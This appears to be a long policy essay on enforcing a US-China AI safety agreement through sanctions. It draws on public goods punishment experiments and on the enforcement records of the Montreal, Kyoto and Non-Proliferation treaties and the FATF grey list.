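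It is harder to say how much the chip controls themselves have encouraged Chinese substitutes. According to China Focus, the controls convinced officials in Beijing that they could not rely on any foreign power for critical technology. But China announced *Made in China 2025*, its plan to replace foreign technology, in 2015, seven years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips. Bauerle Danzman leaves open whether the controls hold China back or guarantee its chipmakers a captive home market. They could do both, slowing Chinese AI over the next few years and strengthening China's chip industry afterwards.

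A country loses some of its leverage even if it never cuts off supplies, because the target starts looking for substitutes as soon as it expects to need them. Resuming sales doesn't restore the old dependence either. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged firms from buying it. Control over chipmaking machines is likely to last longest, since ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and they took decades to develop. An agreement could reasonably rely on that control for a few years, but not for decades.

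### What other states could enforce

The United States can't build its best AI systems alone either. Its firms depend on chip factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea, and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan. Several middle-sized states are therefore weak overall but very strong in one market, and together they could slow both leading powers.

The Netherlands and Taiwan would each have trouble punishing a stronger state alone. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's sales to China, its most valuable company would lose a large part of its income, and China could retaliate against other Dutch exports. A Taiwanese threat to withhold chips from the United States would hardly be credible, since Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence. The strong state in the four-state example could make punishment unprofitable by spending one point on each punisher, and the United States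 and China both have many ways to do the same.

A joint cut-off does more damage than the same suppliers' separate cut-offs added together. If one of three suppliers stops selling, the target buys from the other two and may lose almost nothing. If all three stop, it could lose 15 points or more. But the last supplier still selling can charge almost any price, so each is strongly tempted to keep selling. The group would need to agree before a crisis on a rule for compensating members that lose sales.

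States that host large data centres can also control who uses them. Chinese companies rent computing power in several countries, whose governments could require operators to report big training runs and cut off any customer that breaks an agreed limit. This needs no embargo and costs only the lost rent. But some hosts depend on the United States for their chips. Bauerle Danzman, for example, describes an arrangement that gives the United Arab Emirates access to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Such hosts could be firm with a Chinese customer but much less so with an American one.

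The European Union can use its market to punish foreign companies. Under its AI Act, it can fine a company that provides general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Such fines matter to American and Chinese firms that sell in Europe, but not to a military project or a laboratory that keeps its strongest model for its own research.

Some governments may also be less willing than others to pay for enforcement. In *Luck or merit* (Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues, 2025), players started a public goods game with unequal amounts of money and could vote for a costly central scheme that punished free riding. The poorer players would have gained from a scheme strong enough to deter free riding, but they voted for one only if the inequality came from luck. A country that thinks the leading powers earned their advantage in AI might also hesitate to support penalties against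 them, though a vote among students is weak evidence about foreign policy.

Outside states could probably do the most by choosing which American and Chinese penalties to support. If the United States cut off China's chips after a violation, the penalty would depend on Dutch, Japanese and South Korean firms not filling the gap. If China withheld rare earths, the penalty would depend on Australia and others not supplying them instead. These states could promise in advance to support a penalty only after neutral inspectors had confirmed the violation. Neither the United States nor China could then count on their help to hold back a competitor that had kept the rules.

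## What happens when the parties disagree about the rules

Neutral inspectors can confirm a violation only if the parties agree on what the rule requires. The rule was clear in the four-state example, because every state had 20 points and owed all of them. But two real governments can each believe that they are keeping an agreement and that the other is breaking it. A penalty then falls on a state that thinks it has done nothing wrong.

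### The same game in 16 cities

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) measured how common antisocial punishment is, where players punish people who gave as much as they did or more. They ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The rules were almost the same as Fehr and Gächter's. Players had the same partners in all ten rounds and never learned who had punished them.

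| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in all 16 cities punished free riders about equally hard. In Boston hardly anyone punished a high contributor, but in some cities students punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. The more of this antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Punishment clearly raised contributions in only 11 of the cities, although earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

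Revenge is part of the explanation. Players who lost points to punishment in one round engaged in more antisocial punishment in the next. They couldn't tell who had punished them, so they probably targeted high contributors as the most likely punishers. Free riders who expect to be punished even if they contribute more have less reason to do so, and punished free riders did raise their contributions less in cities with more antisocial punishment.

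Herrmann and his co-authors then compared the results from each city with its country's score on a rule-of-law index and the strength of its civic norms, taken from surveys that asked how far people could justify tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Students in countries that scored low on either measure punished high contributors more. The researchers conclude that private punishment works best where courts and police also work well, and so can't simply replace them. If the same were true between states, sanctions would be less likely to sustain an AI safety agreement, which has no courts or police to enforce it. But the comparison covers only 16 cities, in countries that also differ in wealth, history and much else, so it can't show that weak law causes antisocial punishment.

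### Why students are a poor model of a government

The table is better read as a comparison of cities than as a ranking of nations. The economist Herbert Gintis, in a commentary on the results, linked low antisocial punishment to democracy. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* objected that China scores poorly on democracy and still had relatively little antisocial punishment. Chengdu had the fifth-lowest level of the 16 cities, lower than Zurich and Bonn.

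*The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies* (Weber, Schulz and colleagues, 2023, again including Gächter) casts more doubt on the ranking. It compared students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey, who played only once with punishment, so nobody could take revenge in a later round. Antisocial punishment was about equally common in all four countries, and if anything slightly higher among the Americans and the British. This suggests that much of the antisocial punishment in the 16 cities came from grudges that built up over the rounds. But the two designs also differed in the price of punishment, so the comparison isn't exact.

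Cooperation still differed across the four countries. With punishment available, the British gave 10.4 tokens out of 20 and the Americans 8.1, while the Moroccans and Turks each gave about 5.4. The main reason was what players expected of one another. The same students had first played a game without punishment, in which the gap between the two pairs of countries was smaller. The team estimated that different beliefs about how much others would give explained 37 per cent of the gap in that game, and different willingness to cooperate explained 14 per cent. The Moroccan students also expected less punishment for free riding than the other three groups did. Threats deter only people who expect them to be carried out, and this applies to ministries as well as students.

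Little else in these results applies to governments. Herrmann's team tested an average of 70 students per city, and Weber and colleagues note that representative figures would require about 1,000 people in each country. Unlike the students, a government decides through lawyers, intelligence agencies and rival departments, and usually knows who punished it. Athens's last place in the table is no reason to expect Greece to break its treaties, and Chengdu's good result is no evidence of how Beijing would treat a rival that had kept its word. The mechanism is more likely to carry over than the ranking. A party that thinks its punishment was unjust looks for someone to retaliate against, and may choose a party that was cooperating.

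### When everybody means to cooperate

The label "antisocial" depends on the assumption that every state owes the same amount. Suppose one of the four states is stronger and has 40 points, while the other three still have 20 each. The strong state contributes 20, as much as anyone else, and considers that fair. The fund grows from 80 points to 128, so the strong state ends with 52 points and the others with 32 each. The others think a state with twice the means owes twice as much. If the strong state had contributed all 40 of its points, every state would have ended with 40.

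The other three states punish the strong state, each spending 2 points, and together they take 18 points from it. The strong state falls to 34 points and the others to 30, so the total drops from 148 to 124 although nobody meant to cheat. The strong state has been punished by three states that contributed no more than it did. In Fehl's experiment, punishment by someone who had behaved the same way led to a vendetta about half the time.

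Reuben and Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, studied this kind of disagreement in groups of three. They first asked 225 students in Amsterdam to act as neutral arbitrators and name a fair contribution for each member when one had fallen short. When all three members had 20 points, 74 per cent of the answers were equal contributions. When one member had 40 points, 36 per cent of the answers were proportional to means, 26 per cent equalised earnings, and only 12 per cent were equal contributions.

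Another 210 people then played the game for ten rounds. Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero in every kind of group, regardless of what players thought was fair. With punishment, players with 40 points gave 28.3 on average and those with 20 gave 15.4. Rich and poor players punished by the same standard, that the rich should give roughly twice as much. In other groups, the rich player also had 40 points but could contribute no more than 20. There, both rich and poor players enforced equal contributions, although the rich player earned almost twice as much. The players could not talk to each other, yet they settled on a shared rule, which depended on whether the rich player's contributions were capped.

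Groups had more trouble when everybody had 20 points but one member gained 50% more from the fund than the others. In groups that fell short of full contributions, each side enforced the rule that suited it. The favoured player punished as if everyone should give the same, and the others punished as if the favoured player should give double. This result rests on only six groups, and it mostly disappears when Reuben and Riedl add the four groups that reached full contributions. But they also cite a 2012 experiment by Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, in which groups with unequal benefits retaliated more and earned less than groups of equals. States negotiating over AI are closer to the case of unequal benefits than to that of unequal means, because how much each state gains from a safer world is a matter of opinion.

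Cooperation can survive disagreement about the rules. In *Cooperation between newcomers and incumbents* (Otten, Buskens and colleagues, 2021), a newcomer with a different view of fair shares replaced one member of a group of three, and contributions held up. Players punished low-contributing newcomers about twice as much as low-contributing old members, and the newcomers conformed. However, *Cooperation in changing groups* (Otten, 2023) reports that the newcomers kept their own view of what was fair, and that such groups felt less united. Third countries joining an agreement that Washington and Beijing had drafted would be in much the same position as the newcomers, but neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept that position itself.

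### A local fund and a global one

Parties can also disagree about whom they owe their cooperation to. In *Cooperation, punishment and group change in multilevel public goods experiments*, Otten, Buskens and colleagues divided groups of four into two pairs and gave players a choice of two funds. A token in the local fund paid 0.7 to each member of the player's own pair, and a token in the global fund paid 0.5 to all four players. The global fund was better for the group as a whole because each token paid out 2 in total, compared with 1.4 from the local fund. A player who put everything into the local fund was cooperating with their partner but free riding on the other pair.

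Half of the 220 participants began with this game. The other half first played ten rounds in a single group of four and then met a pair from a different group.

| Average payment into the global fund, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Two-fund game from the start | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Ten rounds in a single group first | 8.3 | 14.7 |

Without the earlier practice, punishment did not increase the global fund. Players without practice also punished more often, 37 per cent of the time against 21 per cent for those with it, which Otten takes as a sign that they were enforcing different rules. He had expected the opposite result because he thought time in a single group would teach people to favour their own side. The two pairs with practice had not practised together, but each had learned to punish people who held back from the group as a whole.

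Kitakaji and Inaba (2026), in *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, got a better result without any practice rounds. In Japan in 2018, 120 students played 20 rounds in groups of six, each made up of two trios. With punishment, the share of points going to the global fund rose from 21 to 44 per cent, and the share that players kept fell from 53 to 25 per cent. Otten's players had less room to improve, since even when nobody could punish they put about three quarters of their tokens into one fund or the other, compared with less than half for Kitakaji and Inaba's players.

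The averages don't show that some groups settled on the global fund and others on the local one. Net earnings did not rise significantly. The figures imply that each player gained about 20 points a round from the higher contributions and lost about 11 to punishment, and with only ten groups on each side, the remaining gain of about 9 points could be luck. Players punished members of the other trio about as much as members of their own. But they were more lenient towards members of their own trio who gave to the local fund, and hardly more lenient towards members of the other trio who gave to theirs. Players didn't know who had punished them or why, and Kitakaji and Inaba think this made it harder for groups to agree on one rule.

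American cooperation with allies on chips and testing resembles a local fund. An American official may sincerely believe it contributes to safety, because it keeps the most powerful systems in what Washington considers careful hands. To a Chinese official, it contributes nothing and may look like an attack. If China built a similar bloc, Washington could react the same way. A bloc can also enforce a standard that harms its members, as it would if it punished them for slowing down. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) found that players used punishment to push one another into behaviour that left the whole group worse off.

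### Where Washington and Beijing differ

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while the MIRI draft uses it to mean AI that could destroy humanity. A clause restricting superintelligence might therefore cover every chatbot on the market under the first definition, but only systems that nobody has built under the second.

The United States and China also differ on what makes AI dangerous. *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the risks of the most powerful systems. Version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which Chinese standards officials released that September, covers weapons and cyberattacks too, but gives far more attention to the loss of human control. Both governments also bring politics into their definitions. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist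 values", and the American plan told officials to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Under a rule against "harmful" AI, each government could accuse the other of a violation because of what the other country's chatbots say about Taiwan.

A deeper disagreement is over who should slow down more. Suppose the largest American training runs use 100 units of computing power and the largest Chinese runs use 40. These numbers are invented, but real figures would raise the same problem.

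| Rule | American limit | Chinese limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both freeze at their present level | 100 | 40 |
| Both cut by half | 50 | 20 |
| Both accept the same cap | 50 | 50 |

Each of these rules treats the parties equally in some sense. A Chinese run of 45 units breaks the first two but complies with the third. In his introduction to the Action Plan, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which fits a freeze much better than a common cap. Chinese officials have argued since 2023 that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Officials on both sides may sincerely hold their view, as Reuben and Riedl's favoured and unfavoured players may have done, but each view also suits the country that holds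 it.

The governments disagree most openly over export controls, with each describing its own as security measures and the other's as coercion. The Action Plan justified denying advanced chips to adversaries on grounds of national security and "geostrategic competition". When China widened its rare earth controls in October 2025, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the move a "global supply-chain power grab". China's commerce ministry accused Washington of a double standard, replying that the American control list covered more than 3,000 items and its own about 900.

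### Would a short list of catastrophes be enough?

One reply is that the parties can leave most of these disagreements unsettled. The United States and China need not agree about censorship, or about who deserves to lead, to agree that nobody should help terrorists build a biological weapon. Official statements give this some support. On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. The next day, his science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The same government can apparently accept enforcement of a narrow ban while refusing a general regulator. In November 2026, Trump and Xi both favoured minimum guardrails and agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations.

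The reply is sound but incomplete, because a penalty imposed after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. The rule has to apply to an earlier step, which brings back the disagreement. Two governments that both fear an engineered plague may still disagree about whether a company must withhold a useful biology model, or may publish one that anyone can download and modify. Wagman's warning signs would fix some of these steps in advance, though the parties could still dispute whether a sign had appeared.

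Items on the list also differ in how much the great powers would have to give up. Neither power loses much by keeping weapons recipes out of commercial chatbots. Both run offensive cyber programmes and would want a definition of cyberattack that excluded their own. Loss of control is the hardest item, because building AI systems that design their successors is the step that most alarms safety researchers and also the one that might win the race. The powers would probably keep to a short list on weapons recipes and be least likely to do so on loss of control. The likely success on weapons recipes is still a reason to start with a short list, provided nobody mistakes it for an agreement on frontier AI.

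### Writing a rule so that a sanction looks like enforcement

If a treaty forbids AI development that "endangers humanity" and Washington penalises a Chinese laboratory for breaking it, the penalty depends on an American judgment about danger, which Beijing can reject. If the treaty instead forbids any training run above 50 units without notice, and inspectors from both countries have measured 60, Beijing has much weaker grounds to object. It may still refuse to comply, but third countries can see that it broke a rule it had agreed to. Because better methods will make any limit obsolete, the treaty would need a fixed date for revising the limit and a default if the parties can't agree on a new one.

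The number must also settle how the burden is shared. In Reuben and Riedl's game, a limit on what the rich player could pay was enough to make equal payments the standard that both sides enforced. If a treaty doesn't specify whether the leader should slow more, governments will have that dispute later, when one is accusing another of a breach. Negotiators can test a draft clause by asking whether each government would accept it if the other invoked it. A requirement that every member have an independent AI regulator would fail this test, because China's regulators answer to the Communist Party and it would be in breach from the first day. Either political system can meet a requirement that inspectors be able to count the chips in a data centre.

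The parties also have to be able to tell a penalty from ordinary rivalry. They could list the export controls that each will keep for military reasons whatever the other does, and the controls that each will lift while the agreement holds. Only reimposing controls from the second list would count as a penalty. To create that list, Washington would have to agree to lift some of its controls, which it may not want to do. Without the list, a cut-off after a violation would look the same as the cut-offs that came before the treaty. Whoever imposes a penalty could also publish the rule, the measurements that showed a violation, and the condition for ending the penalty. Kitakaji and Inaba's players had no such information and had to guess why they were losing points.

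Penalties also need to depend on the target's conduct, not its identity. *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation* (Molenmaker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) found that in groups whose members differed in social background, cooperation deteriorated when players punished for reasons other than low contributions. If the United States penalised a Chinese company for the kind of training run it had tolerated from an ally, even its justified penalties would be suspect afterwards.

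Treaty drafters can't foresee every technique, so some disputes will be in good faith. When a new method doesn't fit the treaty's categories, a joint panel could decide what the rule means from then on, without punishing what a party did before the decision. But whoever finds a gap would get to use it once, and with AI, once may be enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. For the most dangerous kinds of work, the treaty could make both sides suspend the disputed activity until the panel decides. The side that is behind would then be tempted to raise disputes just to stop the leader, so the suspension would have to be short, perhaps a few weeks.

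Otten's practice rounds suggest beginning with a rule that is easy to keep, such as a deadline for reporting AI incidents through the channel the two governments set up in 2026. The comparison is loose, because his pairs practised separately and on an easier problem. But a formal warning for a late report would do little harm, and each government would learn how the other explains a penalty before one affects a training run.

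## What treaties with penalties have achieved

Most players in the experiments were individuals with a few dollars or euros at stake, whereas states are organisations with far more to lose. Higher stakes may matter less than expected. When Martin Kocher, Peter Martinsson and Martine Visser raised the stakes of a public goods game in South Africa in 2008, neither contributions nor punishment clearly changed, though experimenters cannot offer stakes comparable to a lead in AI.

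Experimenters can more easily replace individuals with teams. In *Teams Punish Less* (Auerswald, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013), 280 students in Mannheim played the usual four-player game with the usual one-to-three punishment. Some players were teams of three who had to agree on every move. Everyone played ten rounds without punishment, then ten with it.

| Average per round, in tokens | Individuals | Teams |
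|---|---|---|
| Contribution without punishment | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| Contribution with punishment | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| Spending on punishment | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Earnings without punishment | 24.5 | 25.3 |
| Earnings with punishment | 24.5 | 27.0 |

Teams contributed at least as much as individuals, though the researchers had expected them to contribute less, and spent half as much on punishment. The option to punish therefore left teams richer, while individuals only broke even. This supports applying the laboratory results to governments, though there were only ten groups of individuals. Every group also played the rounds with punishment second, so practice may explain part of the gain.

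Players in the Mannheim game could not retaliate. Kamei and Tabero (2025) allowed retaliation in a similar game with 336 students at the University of York, reported in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*. Each team of three chatted online for a minute before every decision. Punishment did not significantly raise contributions or earnings, for teams or for individuals. Teams that punished a low contributor suffered about as much retaliation as teams that punished a high one. Judging by the chat logs, this may be because teams, even after discussion, mostly punished because low contributions annoyed them and struck back because the punishment annoyed them. Three students talking for a minute are very different from a foreign ministry, so the rest of the evidence has to come from treaties themselves.

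### A trade penalty in the laboratory

Treaty negotiators can also tie an agreement to trade, as Nordhaus proposed for climate. His club depended on outsiders promising not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, dropped that assumption. In their model, members of a linked agreement contribute to the public good, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on everyone else, and the outsiders respond with tariffs of their own. Joining pays only if the number of other countries that have joined is greater than

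$$\hat{k} = \frac{N-1}{2} + \frac{\alpha-\beta}{2(b-c)}$$

*N* is the number of countries, *α* − *β* is what a country gains by not contributing, and *b* − *c* is what it gains from free trade with one partner instead of a tariff war. Since the second term is always positive, more than half of the other countries must join before joining is worthwhile. Below that point every country does better outside, so the agreement tends to end up with all countries or none. If trade is worth too little compared with free riding, it ends up with none in any case.

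This was tested on 600 students in Germany, in groups of five. Free riding gained a player 3 tokens a round, and open trade was worth either 3 tokens or 1 token per partner. When trade was worth 3, a player gained by joining once three of the other four had joined. When it was worth 1, a player gained only if all four had joined. Each group played five blocks of five rounds and voted before every block after the first on whether to link trade to the public good. In some groups, a single vote put everyone in the linked game, where each player could still choose whether to contribute. In others, the link needed three votes, or four when trade was worth 1, and those who voted for it had to contribute for the whole block.

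| Last five rounds | Groups that linked | Contributions in linked groups | Earnings in linked groups | Earnings in unlinked groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable trade, one vote enough | 80% | 94% | 21.7 | 17.9 |
| Valuable trade, majority that commits itself | 95% | 99% | 21.6 | 18.8 |
| Less valuable trade, one vote enough | 75% | 72% | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| Less valuable trade, majority that commits itself | 75% | 100% | 14.0 | 10.2 |

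In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), the link worked well when trade was valuable. When trade was less valuable and one vote was enough to adopt the link, all 20 groups tried it at the first opportunity, and about half failed to cooperate under it. Groups rarely recovered from failure. In 15 of 18 cases, they either kept failing or gave up the link. Groups that needed a majority started more slowly, but nearly all of those that linked then cooperated fully. A majority vote without the commitment did no better than a single vote, and the paper concludes that a link needs both the majority vote and the commitment.

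With only two countries, the formula requires each to gain more from open trade with the other than from cheating. The existing chip controls make that condition harder to meet. Washington and Beijing could reopen some of the chip trade when they sign, or put other trade at risk too, so that each would lose more if the agreement failed.

### Montreal: a threat that members never carried out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by restricting CFCs and related chemicals. CFCs were then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Rich countries first agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998, and later agreed to stop almost entirely by the end of 1995. Developing countries had until 2010.

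*Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), requires members to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. The 1987 original, also published by UNEP, already banned imports from them. A non-member is exempt if a meeting of the members finds that it is keeping the limits, so the ban is aimed at countries that don't keep them, and staying outside the treaty is not itself an offence. The ban would have cost members very little, since they were giving up these chemicals themselves, and it kept CFC factories from moving to countries without limits. Members also planned to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. Experts judged this impracticable, and a ban on goods made with the help of an illegally trained AI system would run into the same difficulty.

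*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that members never had to impose the trade restrictions because the threat was enough. Every member state of the United Nations has since joined.

The obvious rival explanation, which has considerable support, is that CFCs were easy to replace. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth over $1.3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country took part. The United States was therefore very close to Olson's privileged case, and needed no threat of penalties to act. Barrett adds that the companies making CFCs were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed.

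Substitutes for CFCs looked much less certain before the Montreal Protocol than they do now. American industry insisted that no affordable alternatives existed, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), when the country had more than $128 billion of equipment that relied on CFCs. DuPont, the largest American producer, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives on the market within about five years, given the right incentives. The substitutes were cheap partly because governments had promised companies a market for them, and any country still free to export CFCs would have undermined that promise.

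*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) used the dates on which countries joined to estimate whether each ratification sped up or delayed the next. It found that early ratifications sped up later ones, whereas free riding would have led countries to wait while others joined. Barrett and Dannenberg take this as a sign that the trade ban worked.

The Montreal Protocol's trade threat did not bring in every country. China and India stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to cover developing countries' costs of switching away from CFCs. The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and members set aside another $80 million for China and India. Cheap substitutes probably explain why rich countries kept tightening the rules, and the trade threat helps explain why no country became a haven for CFC factories. For China and India, the money seems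 to have mattered more than the substitutes or the trade threat. The OECD warned that separating the effect of the trade measures from that of the rest of the package is not straightforward.

Members of the Montreal Protocol that broke its rules mostly received help. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals and paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. This resembles the approach the Chayeses recommended. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and the following year they traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell without any trade penalty. CFCs drift into air that anyone can sample, whereas an AI training run leaves no such trace.

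### Kyoto: a penalty the offender pays to itself

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave most rich countries a limit on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. A compliance committee judged whether they kept to it. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to emit 130 tonnes less than whatever limit it accepted for the next period, and it lost the right to sell emission permits.

Barrett explained in 2008 that this penalty would not deter anyone because the next limit needed the offender's consent. A country that would have accepted a limit of 1,000 tonnes, but has 130 tonnes to make up, can insist on 1,130 and be no worse off. It can also refuse a second limit, or miss that one too and carry the shortfall forward. The penalty was not legally binding either, because that would have required an amendment that countries could decline to ratify. Other members also had mixed feelings about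 suspending a country from trading, because shutting out a large seller would raise the price of permits for the countries that needed to buy them, and shutting out a large buyer would lower it for the sellers.

Barrett contrasted this with a trade dispute. The United States put tariffs on foreign steel in 2002, and WTO judges ruled against it. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The injured party imposed that penalty, and it did not need the offender's cooperation. (Antigua had the same legal right against the United States and could do almost nothing with it.)

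Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25 per cent above the 1990 level. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the treaty. He said that meeting the target would require spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign permits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the compliance period ended, and Canada faced no penalty. The second round of limits ran from 2013 to 2020 but did not become legally binding until 31 December 2020, so a penalty that relied on it would have come too late anyway.

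All 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto's first round met their obligations, according to Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016). Only nine of them emitted more than their limit and had to make up the difference with permits. The group's combined emissions were far below its combined limit, largely because the economies of Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours had collapsed after 1990, before the treaty was drafted. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted this near-perfect compliance with undemanding limits. Canada, which had a demanding target, withdrew from the treaty.

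The committee had some success with smaller matters. It suspended Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and a few others from permit trading because their emission records were faulty, and all of them fixed the records and regained their rights. A country can fix its records quickly, and the right to trade had immediate value. An AI safety agreement could probably enforce reporting duties in the same way, but the same penalty is unlikely to stop a member from leaving when the main rule becomes expensive, especially if leaving cancels the debt.

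### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a judge with five vetoes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. The treaty contains no penalty. The Council decides case by case whether to impose one, and any of its permanent members can veto it. Those members are the five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

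**North Korea.** In 1993 IAEA inspectors asked to see two sites where they suspected North Korea was hiding evidence about its plutonium. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended that decision, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. That deal broke down, and North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. The IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council a month later, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

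The Council increased the penalties after further tests. By the end of 2017 it had banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped the country's oil imports. North Korea's recorded exports to China, by far its largest customer, fell by nearly 90 per cent in 2018. North Korea kept its weapons, and in 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 50 warheads. Enforcement has since weakened. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions in 2022. In 2024 Russia, which by then was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked violations.

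The sanctions placed a large burden on ordinary North Koreans and a smaller one on China, which lost trade and feared a collapse on its border. They also came late, and a state that already has the weapon can accept further penalties in order to keep it. The same problem would arise with a state that already had a decisive lead in AI.

**Iran.** The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006 over its uranium enrichment. American and European measures against its oil sales from 2012 hurt much more, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in return for relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran complied for about another year and then began to break the limits, much like the wrongly punished contributors in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment.

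The 2015 Iran nuclear deal prevented permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their veto to block the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called the step invalid, and China, the main buyer of Iranian oil, continued to buy it.

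The fighting began before the UN sanctions returned. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then restricted inspections, and the agency lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. At the end of February 2026, five months after the sanctions returned, the United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign. Iran struck Israel and Gulf states that hosted American forces, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which hurt oil importers around the world. A ceasefire in April halted most of the fighting. When the campaign began, the restored sanctions had been in place too briefly to show whether they could have produced a deal. The attacks showed other governments that a dispute over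 inspections can end in war, which may make some of them more careful and others more eager to have a bomb.

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept it, but this may be because most of them never wanted nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to allow for this by comparing countries that were similarly likely to join, and still found that membership made a country less likely to seek the bomb. Nicholas Miller (2014) gives sanctions some of the credit. He found that American penalties rarely stopped a programme that was already under way, but that countries that depended on the United States seldom started one after Congress made the penalties credible in the late 1970s. The countries that went ahead anyway mostly had little to lose from American penalties. South Korea, which relied on American troops for its defence, had already cancelled its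 purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976 under American pressure.

If Miller is right, sanctions have had more successes than failures, but the successes are less visible than the failures in North Korea and Iran. Those successes depended on a strong state threatening a weaker one that relied on it, and neither the United States nor China relies on the other in that way. Many of the countries that gave up the bomb also had an ally's nuclear weapons to protect them. Chinese leaders are very unlikely to accept an American promise of protection in place of their own advanced AI.

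### The Financial Action Task Force: letting banks do the punishing

The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 without a treaty, and its 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing are not legally binding. Officials from other countries visit a country and grade its laws and how well it applies them. If they find serious gaps and the country doesn't close them, FATF's members can put it on a public "grey list" until it completes an agreed plan. FATF asks governments to take stronger measures against countries on its "black list", which for most of the past few years has included only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

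FATF asks banks only to take account of the risk when they deal with grey-listed countries. Many banks go further and ask for more paperwork, charge more, or close accounts, because they risk a large fine if they handle dirty money. The penalty therefore needs no coalition of governments and hardly any public money. The listed country bears the cost, as do honest people who send money home to their families. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its annual output. Other studies have found smaller effects or none, so this figure is uncertain.

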